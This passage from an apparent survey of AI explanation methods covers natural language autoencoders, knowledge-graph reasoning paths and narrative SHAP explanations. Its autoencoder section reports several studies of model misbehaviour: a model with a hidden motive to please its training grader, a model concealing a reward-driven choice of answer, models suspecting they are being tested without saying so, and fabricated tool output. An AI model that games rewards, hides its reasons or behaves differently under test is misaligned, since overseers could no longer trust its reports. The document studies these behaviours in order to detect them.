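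4. The software measures the squared distance between h and AR(z). It adjusts the reconstructor to shrink this distance and rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to small distances.

The quantity to minimise is the average error over many activations and the texts written for them:

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the *fraction of variance explained*:

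FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that reconstructing from the texts was no more accurate than guessing the average.

This formula does not require the text to be readable or true. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did turn to gibberish while the FVE rose. Two measures keep the text readable. The first is a *warm start* for both copies before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway and summarises what a model would use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The second measure is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty during the main training,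 which increases as the verbalizer's word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also paraphrased the finished texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor probably used the texts' ordinary meaning rather than a code hidden in the wording.

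However, the warm start affects the wording of the texts. Its instructions told Claude to focus on what the model "must be thinking about", so when an NLA describes a model as expecting or suspecting something, that wording comes partly from Claude's guesses about what was going on inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

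### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break between them already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

To test this, the researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

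Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though a similar replacement worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

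Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers brought a penalty, without naming any number to choose. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. However, small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

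### From Russian answers to faulty training data

The most convincing case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model later answered in Russian. It still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the model answered, and even before the user mentioned vodka. In five conversations that each ended in a different language, the texts kept referring to the language the model would later answer in, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

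This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. They used the NLA's texts to decide what to search for, but the evidence for the cause comes from the training data, so it doesn't depend on whether any sentence the NLA produced is true.

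Finding causes this way is still unreliable. Anthropic had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive: to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the system that graded its answers during training. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

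### Which claims to believe

The texts contain many false statements. For example, the text for the couplet quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which do not appear in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims about the input substantial, and it stayed roughly flat throughout training.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the NLA's claims with the original passages. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether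 a particular claim was true.

All these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the passage. They don't show how often the NLA is wrong about what the model is doing with the input, which a user who wants an explanation needs to know.

Other experiments suggest that the verbalizer reads the activation rather than merely guessing the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Although the NLAs weren't trained on activations from these models, the secret word appeared in their texts at 14% to 27% of positions.

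In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations, then checked whether the NLA's text for the result contained the expected word. For example, they subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and looked for "queen" in the text. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the text contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never contained the subtracted word.

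### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (October 2026) object that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation truly. They imagine an NLA text that says the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the list of words, deleting the remark about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false remark, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstructed activation.

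In the heart-disease case, the descriptions "a man of 58 with chest pain, whose age decides the matter" and "a man of 58 with chest pain, whose age makes no difference" might lead to almost the same reconstruction, even though they disagree about the one thing the doctor wants to know, which is whether the man's age matters.

The deletion results fit this objection. Removing a false claim related to the passage harmed the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one, so claims close to the subject help the reconstructor even when they are false. Šekrst and Geld also point out that if the training penalised falsehood, the rate of false claims should have fallen.

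They accept that the steering experiments provide a different kind of evidence, because these check the text against the model's own behaviour. If the text about the rabbit had nothing to do with the planned rhyme, changing the rabbit to a mouse should not have changed the rhyme as expected. They find the reward experiment less convincing. In their view, it shows that the edited state affects which number the model chooses, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The model might have responded to the added activation much as it would to a written instruction that even numbers bring a penalty.

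Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat reconstruction as proof either. They use the texts to form hypotheses and test them by other means, as they did with the faulty training data. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the correct 491. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this. The objection therefore doesn't undermine these findings, but it applies to any NLA text that a reader accepts without other evidence.

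It matters most when no independent check exists, as when Anthropic uses NLAs to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The NLA texts suggested this suspicion for 26% of problems on a well-known coding benchmark and for fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The share tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they steered the model with activations from a prompt that announced a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial would pass the same checks. The steering result is harder to explain this way, because the activations came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned a test. But it shows only that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when researchers insert it, not that the model believed it was being tested in the original conversations.

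Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate the words that identify a state from the claims about what that state does. Researchers could then edit one of those claims, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. Until a claim passes such a test, the report should mark it as a hypothesis.

### What a higher score leaves out

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence on whether better reconstruction makes the texts more useful. In November 2026, they reported experiments with NLAs for Qwen3-8B on three tasks modelled on real audits:

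- *Unreported knowledge.* The texts had to reveal a writer's age group or native language, or the period when someone wrote a book. When Qwen3-8B itself had to guess these facts, it was nearly always more accurate with the NLA's texts than with the original writing.
- *Influence of a hint.* Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option 30 times and then marked a wrong one. A judge had to tell from the NLA's text whether the square had caused a wrong answer. To establish the truth, the researchers ran the question again without the misleading square.
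- *Fabrication.* Qwen needed a broken tool to look something up and invented the result. The texts had to show that it was making things up, for example by describing its output as "mock license records".

The researchers then changed the verbalizer's input from one layer's activations to activations from many layers, plus a summary of activations from earlier in the text. In a short final stage of training, they also had Claude Opus 4.8 reward true claims and penalise false ones. The resulting NLA did better on most tests, and its claims about the input were substantially more accurate. When the researchers instead rewarded true claims throughout training, the texts contained fewer errors mainly because they were vaguer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes another training method for reducing false content.

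Further ordinary training did not always help. Scores on every test rose steeply over the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at identifying when a book was written and at naming the technique Qwen had used to solve a mathematics problem. The reconstruction score kept improving throughout. These measurements support Šekrst and Geld's argument that a text can become better at identifying an activation while losing information that an auditor wants.

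The new design did not improve detection of a hint's influence, and neither did further rounds after the first 100. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite *Would this change your answer?*, which trained models to predict the effects of edits to a prompt. In that study, NLAs and other methods that read activations predicted these effects no better than a method that saw only the conversation. An NLA might therefore report that the model has registered the patient's age without helping anyone predict the model's answer for a man of 45.

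### Who reads these texts, and how far they trust them

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the team was shifting towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn to practical problems a year earlier (Smith and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

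It is also impractical to use an NLA on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made fabrications easier to spot, because signs of them are spread throughout the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they show up mostly at a single token.

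In nearly all these experiments, language models rather than people graded the texts or used them in an audit. Two of the NLA's developers graded 186 texts by hand for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, and they agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time. None of the experiments tested whether people without specialist training understand the texts, or whether the texts help them predict a model's answers.

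People may have difficulty interpreting NLA texts. The NLAs' writing got worse during training, and the text for the couplet's line break runs to five dense paragraphs that mix the planned rhyme with invented quotations. Anthropic nevertheless announced the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read such descriptions will treat an NLA's output as testimony, or take the absence of incriminating output as proof of innocence. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many texts and compare them with the original conversation, but a patient who saw only one text could do neither.

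## Does tying an answer to a knowledge graph explain it?

The facts in a knowledge graph are easier to check than a natural language autoencoder's text, because a reader can look up each fact as a separate entry. Researchers have therefore built systems in which a language model answers by following links in a graph, and these systems show users the links as the explanation.

### Following links from question to answer

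A knowledge graph stores each fact as a *triple* of two entities and the relation between them. Most of the question-answering experiments below use Freebase, a graph of about 126 million triples, with 88 million entities and 20,000 kinds of relation.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, give the example of a question about which type of government the country with the Northern District has. No single triple contains the answer, but two together do:

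1. Northern District → is a first-level division of → Israel
2. Israel → has the form of government → parliamentary system

This chain is a reasoning path. Removing its entities leaves a *relation path*, here "is a first-level division of" followed by "has the form of government". Following the same relation path from Bavaria or Queensland would answer the same question about them.

### Planning the route first

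The system that Luo and colleagues built, also called Reasoning on Graphs, answers a question in three steps:

1. *Planning.* The model reads the question and generates three relation paths that might lead to the answer.
2. *Retrieval.* Ordinary software starts at the entity in the question, follows each relation path through the graph and collects all the reasoning paths that match.
3. *Reasoning.* The model reads the question and the retrieved paths, then writes an answer and an explanation that cites them.

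For a question q, a graph G and a relation path z, the probability of the answer a is

P(a | q, G) = Σ P(a | q, z, G) · P(z | q)

where the sum runs over the possible relation paths. P(z | q) is the planning step, and P(a | q, z, G) covers retrieval and reasoning.

A language model doesn't come with information about which relations a particular graph contains, so the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on questions paired with the shortest paths between the entity in the question and the correct answer. These paths are a rough guide to good reasoning, because a short path can connect two entities by coincidence.

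### Blocking paths that don't exist

Nothing in this design stops the model from misquoting the paths in its explanation. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that found such errors in 33% of the earlier system's reasoning. Their own system prevents them during generation:

1. Software collects every path of up to two links that starts at an entity in the question.
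2. It writes each path as text, splits the text into tokens and stores them in a *prefix tree*, in which paths that begin the same way share a branch until they differ.
3. A small model generates a path token by token. At each step, the software multiplies the probability of every possible token by 1 if it continues a branch of the tree and by 0 if it doesn't. If the only branch after "Northern District → is a first-level division of" leads to "Israel", the model cannot write "Jordan".
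4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model proposes an answer. It produces ten paths this way, each with its own answer.
5. A larger general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o mini, reads all ten and gives the final answer.

In *Explore-on-Graph*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on example paths or bound by fixed rules miss unusual routes through the graph. A model that has learned to find people in London who work for Google may overlook someone there who works for its subsidiary YouTube. Yan and colleagues first trained small models on long reasoning traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written about graph questions. They then let the models try different routes and rewarded them for correct answers and for mentioning the facts on a reference path.

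The table shows how often the systems answered correctly on two sets of questions about Freebase facts. WebQSP is easier, while CWQ includes questions that need four or more links. The papers define a correct answer slightly differently, so small gaps between scores mean little.

| System | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B without a graph | 64.4% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning on Graphs (Llama 2 7B) | 85.7% | 62.6% |
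| Graph-constrained Reasoning (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini) | 92.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 with the graph in its prompt | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the graph in its prompt | 92.1% | 71.9% |
| Explore-on-Graph (Llama 3.1 8B) | 92.8% | 86.6% |

Developers have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with stronger models, so Explore-on-Graph's lead on CWQ may no longer hold. The benefit was smaller in medicine, where Graph-constrained Reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's score on exam questions from 75% to 79%, and ChatGPT's from 64% to 66%.

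### Two meanings of "faithful"

All three papers describe their systems' reasoning as faithful. In the 2025 paper, Luo and colleagues count reasoning as faithful if the graph contains the path. By that definition, 100% of their system's correct answers came with faithful reasoning, because the prefix tree prevents the system from generating a path that isn't in the graph. But a path can be in the graph without having played any part in the answer, and it would then be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

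One of the paper's examples illustrates the difference. Asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the system with the prefix tree wrote the path "JaMarcus Russell → place of birth → Mobile" and correctly answered "Mobile". Without the prefix tree, the model wrote a path that gave his birthplace as Tampa, but still answered "Mobile, Alabama". It evidently produced the answer from what it had already learned, without using its path. The prefix tree replaced the false path with a true one, but this doesn't show that the model had begun to rely on the true path.

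Such cases seem to be common on CWQ. Without the prefix tree, only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph, yet accuracy hardly changed. On WebQSP, accuracy fell without the tree, so valid paths probably helped with some of its questions.

The 2023 paper has better evidence that models use the paths they retrieve. Luo and colleagues measured F1, a score that penalises both wrong and missing answers. On WebQSP it was 70.8 with the planned paths, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random ones. The model therefore used the paths, and irrelevant ones made its answers worse. But it could also answer many of the questions from memory, since it scored 49.7 without any paths. These averages cannot show whether a particular answer came from the path or from memory.

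In Explore-on-Graph, the reward for following a path is also a weak test of whether the model used that path. For each triple on the reference path, the software checks whether the names of both entities and the relation appear anywhere in the reasoning trace. The reward is the share of triples that pass. Yan and colleagues describe this as a score of how faithfully the reasoning follows the correct path, but a model could mention a fact, reject it, and still earn the reward.

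A path can be valid without supporting the answer. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, Graph-constrained Reasoning followed a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is right, but two people can have a child without being married. A path through a child from an earlier relationship would be just as valid and would lead to the wrong person.

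### Removing facts to test whether they matter

*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) drastically changed the meaning and structure of knowledge graphs and found that models using the altered graphs performed as well as before. In a user study, neither the original graphs nor the altered ones plausibly explained the models' predictions.

Newer methods remove parts of the graph and measure how much the answer changes, as perturbation methods do with parts of a prompt. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, apply this to systems in which a language model first builds a graph from documents. For each question:

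1. The system retrieves the relevant part of the graph and merges duplicates, such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson".
2. The model answers using this part of the graph.
3. The software removes one entity with all its links, or one link on its own, and the model answers again. It repeats this for every entity or link.
4. It scores each removed part p by how much the new answer aₚ differs from the original answer a₀:

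Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ)

Here, sim is the semantic similarity of the two answers. Finally, the software divides all the scores by the highest one, so the most important part always scores 1.

This last step can make trivial differences look important. Suppose the model has memorized the answer, and removing three facts in turn changes only its wording, with similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. The raw scores are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, but after the division they become 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The third fact would then look decisive to a user, even though the answer did not depend on any of the three.

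Text similarity is a poor measure of change in other ways too. "He has heart disease" and "He does not have heart disease" are about the same topic and share most of their words, so their similarity may be high although they contradict each other. A correct answer in different words may score lower. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) avoids this problem on multiple-choice questions by reporting which option the model picks after each removal. This shows whether the answer changed, but misses changes in probability too small to alter the choice. As with deletion from a prompt, removing one fact may also have no effect if another path leads to the same answer.

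Li and colleagues tested XGRAG on questions about stories and trivia, using five small open models. By removing entities, XGRAG identified the important parts with an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.54 for RAG-Ex, an older method that removes words from retrieved text. On one story, "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41 when XGRAG did not merge duplicate entities, because information about the same thing was scattered over several entities.

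But these scores do not measure whether XGRAG finds the facts that the model used. The researchers again used text similarity to decide which parts of the graph were important, counting every part that resembled the answer. For example, the entity "Clothes" counted as important when the answer was that two characters "set off to wash clothes". A method could therefore score well by picking out words related to the answer, even if they had not influenced it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on similarity may introduce bias, and suggest using human judgments in future.

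KG-SMILE removes several triples at once. In *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) built a graph of diabetes-related facts and made 20 versions of it with random triples missing. GPT-3.5 answered the same question with each version, and the software measured how similar each answer was to the original answer. It then fitted a linear model to get importance scores, much as ContextCite does for sentences, and showed the scores as colours on the graph.

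The researchers tested this on ten questions, checking whether the highlighted entities were the ones that should matter. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a relevant entity gets a higher score than an irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.878 when the model always chose its most probable token and 0.744 when it chose more randomly. As with XGRAG, this tests relevance, and an entity can be relevant to a question without having affected the answer.

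The paper also reports a "faithfulness" score, which is the correlation, over the ten questions, between AUC and GPT-3.5's accuracy on outside benchmarks. A high value would show that the highlighting is better where the model is more accurate, not that the highlighted facts caused the answers. The reported values are also inconsistent, since the correlation with more random answers is 0.070 in the text and 0.846 in the table.

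The linear model fitted its data almost perfectly, with squared errors of around 10⁻³¹, but this is weak evidence that its scores would predict the effect of removing other facts. A fit this close usually happens when a model has at least as many adjustable coefficients as data points. ContextCite checked its scores against new deletions, which is a much harder test.

### What people made of graph explanations

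Most studies of graph-based explanations have asked people what they like. In *User Preferences for Large Language Model versus Template-Based Explanations of Movie Recommendations*, Albert, Balfroid and colleagues (2024) asked 25 AI researchers to compare three explanations of why a system had recommended a film. For the first, a template turned a path in the graph into a sentence, for example that *The Hunger Games: Mockingjay – Part 1* is from the 2010s, like *A Quiet Place*. For the second, a language model rephrased that sentence, and for the third, it wrote an explanation directly from the graph.

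The participants liked the third version best, mainly because it was more detailed and pleasant to read, but opinions varied widely and the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The study measured only preferences. The details that people liked may be a problem, because the language models often added information that was not in the graph. Most of it seemed correct, but nobody had verified it, and it could not have been a reason for the recommendation. *X-KGRank* (2026), which also deals with film recommendations, reports a trade-off between the quality of explanations and their factual reliability when small models write them.

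The recommendation system calculated its suggestions from the links in the graph, so a path in the graph could describe part of the actual calculation. This made the graph a better source of explanations here than it is for a language model's answers. The template followed the path most closely, but participants found it less appealing.

*Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (Schiese, Perevalov and Both, 2025) evaluates a different kind of explanation. Component-based systems consist of separate programs, such as one that finds names in the question and another that matches them to entities in the graph. The explanations described in plain English the data each program requested and produced. Three specialists in question answering rated them from 1 to 5.

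| Explanation | Template | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested data: correctness | 3.67 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| Requested data: usefulness | 3.67 | 4.06 | 4.11 |
| Produced data: overall quality | 3.70 | 3.59 | 3.71 |

The table shows results from prompts with two examples for requested data and one example for produced data. The language models did better than templates at explaining requested data, but no better at explaining produced data, where they sometimes left out or invented values. The experts did not have to use the explanations for a task, such as finding a fault, so the study did not measure objective understanding. The explanations also describe only each program's input and output. If a program matched a name to the wrong entity, the explanation would include the match but not the reason for it.

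Participants in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) said they preferred graphs but gave higher ratings to explanations in the form of a dialogue. The study also tested objective understanding, and according to *Graphionale*, text sometimes did better than graphs.

*Graphionale* describes the largest of these experiments, with 204 participants. The experiment used argument maps rather than a knowledge graph. The nodes in an argument map are statements, and the links show which statements support or contradict others. GPT-5.4 produced a map for each question, and participants saw either the map or a text version with the same content. Half the groups solved verbal logic problems, and the others solved visual puzzles that involved completing a pattern.

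Each person answered 15 questions. For each, they gave a first answer, saw the model's reasons and could then change it. For five questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer. The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of seeing a map instead of text.

| | Verbal problems | Hard verbal problems | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was wrong | −14.4 | −19.9 | no clear difference |
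| Rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |

On easy verbal problems, the maps made no reliable difference. On the visual puzzles, they also made people 18.6 points more likely to reject the model's answer when it was right. The researchers think the maps exposed gaps in verbal arguments but forced people to translate visual patterns into abstract statements.

On both kinds of task, people gave higher ratings to the less effective format. Those who solved verbal problems were less satisfied with maps than with text (by 0.76 points) and found maps more demanding. On visual puzzles, people were more satisfied with maps (by 0.74 points) and found them more helpful, although they made worse decisions with them. They also spent less time on each question with maps than with text (28 seconds compared with 37).

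The experiment measured participants' decisions objectively, but their understanding only by self-rating. It also provides little evidence on whether maps help people understand a model. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 each answer, whether or not it was correct, and had it write reasons for it. Participants therefore judged arguments for answers the model had been given, and the structure of those arguments was not evidence of how a model had reached the answers.

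### What a path leaves out

A path cannot include a fact that the graph lacks. If the fact needed is missing, the model in Graph-constrained Reasoning must still complete some path in the prefix tree. It may then present a true fact that doesn't answer the question, with no warning that anything is missing. The limit of two links causes a similar problem. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the system was right on 79.0% of CWQ questions that needed one link, but on only 47.7% of those that needed four or more. Explore-on-Graph can fill some gaps by inference, as it did when an entity in the graph had no name. This makes it more useful, but a reader cannot look up a guessed link in the graph.

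Facts also go out of date, and a path may not show when they were true. Luo and colleagues discuss a question about the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. One path through the St. Louis Cardinals leads to Busch Stadium and another to Roger Dean Stadium. Neither path contains a date or explains why the model chose Busch Stadium. ChatGPT answered "Sportsman's Park", where the team played in 1946. Luo and colleagues treat this as a hallucination, but it is a reasonable answer if the question is about that year.

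Some errors happen before the path begins, when software matches the words in the question to entities in the graph. The 2023 system relies on these matches already being correct. "Northern District" could refer to places in several countries, and when Luo and colleagues put the question to ChatGPT, it responded with a question about which country they meant. The path hides this ambiguity, though Luo and colleagues present ChatGPT's response as a lack of knowledge. The path starts at the district in Israel, so a user who meant another district would get a wrong answer along with a path made of two true facts.

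When a language model builds the graph from documents, as in XGRAG, the links may be wrong. A reader then has to check them against the documents, and the graph loses much of its advantage over a list of quoted passages.

For other questions, no path through the graph settles the answer. A medical graph can record that chest pain on exertion is a symptom of coronary artery disease and that high cholesterol raises the risk. But judging whether the 58-year-old man has the disease requires weighing his pain, his age and his normal cholesterol. The path from chest pain to heart disease would be equally valid for the 45-year-old man, for whom the model answers no. A graph is even less able to settle moral dilemmas. GPT-5.2's choice between four men and four women depended on how it valued their lives, and no chain of facts about the people in the road determines that choice.

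## Do narrative explanations make predictions easier to understand?

Attribution scores show how heavily each fact counted towards an answer, which a path through a knowledge graph doesn't. But many people find a table or chart of scores hard to read, so researchers use language models to turn the scores into narrative explanations. In most of this work, a smaller model trained on a table of data makes the prediction, such as the price of a house or the risk that a borrower will default, and the language model only describes how the smaller model reached it.

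### From a table of scores to a paragraph

The process usually has three steps:

1. The predictive model produces an output, such as a house price.
2. SHAP or a similar method scores each input. SHAP scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.
3. A language model receives the highest scores, the input values and a description of the task, and writes a few sentences of prose.

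Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tables like this one:

| Feature | This house | Average house | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second floor | 854 sq ft | 583 sq ft | +$12,758 |
| Year of construction | 2003 | 1976 | +$9,116 |
| Basement | 856 sq ft | 1,074 sq ft | −$6,158 |

A narrative that stays close to the table might read: "The second floor, which is larger than average, adds about $12,800 to the predicted price. Construction in 2003 adds about $9,100. The basement, which is smaller than average, takes off about $6,200." A reader can check every number and direction against the table.

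Now suppose the language model adds, "Newer houses are worth more because they cost less to maintain." The table contains nothing about maintenance, and the predictive model may have learned only that houses built later sold for more. The added sentence makes the narrative more satisfying and may be true, but it is a guess about the housing market rather than information about the predictive model.

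Even without such additions, a narrative can be no more faithful to the predictive model than the scores it is based on, and scoring methods can disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME scores for the inputs of a credit model. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. A language model could therefore describe each ranking accurately and produce two quite different narratives.

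A narrative based on correct scores can also leave out something the applicant would want to know. In the same credit model, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features. Pratama and Tseng explain that the lender's grade for the loan already reflects past defaults, so the model gets the information from the grade. A narrative based on the top scores would mention the grade but not the past default.

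### XAIstories and Explingo

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, an early system of this kind built with GPT-4. GPT-4 receives the SHAP table and instructions to write a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. The story must focus on the largest scores, be at most eight sentences long and end with a summary.

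In one of the paper's examples, a credit model rejected an unemployed 27-year-old. In the story, the applicant lives in "their own house", but according to the table he rents. The researchers used the first story GPT-4 produced and did not comment on this error.

XAIstories can also explain image classifiers, using counterfactuals instead of scores. One classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, but changed its answer when the researchers blurred a cloud. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might look like a missile's trail. The blurring shows that the cloud mattered, but not why, so GPT-4 was guessing about the trail. In 82 completed surveys, people found such stories at least as convincing as their own explanations 75.4% of the time. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 had no counterfactual to work from, so most of the stories' persuasiveness did not depend on evidence about the classifier.

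*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) added a way to catch bad narratives. The system uses GPT-4o in two roles. The *narrator* turns SHAP scores into prose, imitating a few examples the user wrote. The *grader* compares the narrative with the SHAP scores and the user's examples, and marks it for accuracy, completeness and similarity of style. A formula is used to mark its length. If a narrative gets a low grade, the software can show the ordinary chart instead.

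The grader's accuracy labels matched human labels on 48 of 50 narratives. It passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. However, the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 50 narratives until it did well, so it would probably make more mistakes on new ones.

Imitating a user's style seemed to make the narratives less accurate. Without examples, they scored 4.0 out of 4 for accuracy and 2.5 for style. With five handwritten examples, accuracy fell to 3.1 and style rose to 3.6. With one handwritten example and three that the system had generated and approved, they scored 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for style. Some of the apparent loss came from the grader. It rejected a correct statement that a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous, and marked down phrases such as "larger file size" because it had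 no averages to compare them with.

*GraphXAIN* (Cedro and Martens, 2024) applied the same idea to graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. In its example, the network uses a basketball player's statistics and Twitter connections to predict whether he earns more than the median salary. The existing method GNNExplainer picks out the most influential features and connections, and GPT-4o turns them into a story.

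Cedro and Martens distinguish a *description*, which lists important features, from a *narrative*, which joins them into a chain of cause and effect. They prefer narratives because people find them easier to follow and remember. But GNNExplainer's output doesn't include causes. One player's most important connection was to a player with a low salary, which seems to be evidence against a high salary. In GPT-4o's narrative, this connection might indicate "an underappreciated yet impactful social influence". The paper gives several such examples but does not test them on readers.

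### Checking a narrative against its table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, check narratives by turning them back into data. A second language model reads the narrative and a list of the features, without seeing the scores. For each feature that the narrative mentions, it extracts three things:

- the *rank*, or how important the feature appears to be compared with the others
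- the *sign*, or whether it raised or lowered the prediction
- the *value*, such as two goals scored

Ordinary software then compares these with the original table.

To measure how often this check misses errors, the researchers shuffled the scores in 60 tables before GPT-4o wrote the narratives. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that people had written from correct tables. Seven of the eight did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording, so there was one false alarm among 53 correct narratives. The shuffled tables were an easy test because each narrative probably contained several errors, so the result doesn't show how often the check would miss a single wrong sign in an otherwise correct paragraph.

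The table below shows how well narratives about football matches, loans and school results agreed with their SHAP tables. The ranges cover four runs.

| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| People | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

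These are percentages of features, and each narrative covered four features. In GPT-4o's worst run, 1.7% of the signs were wrong, so as many as one narrative in 15 could contain a wrong sign. Some of these errors may only be unclear wording. All four models are old, and newer ones may do better.

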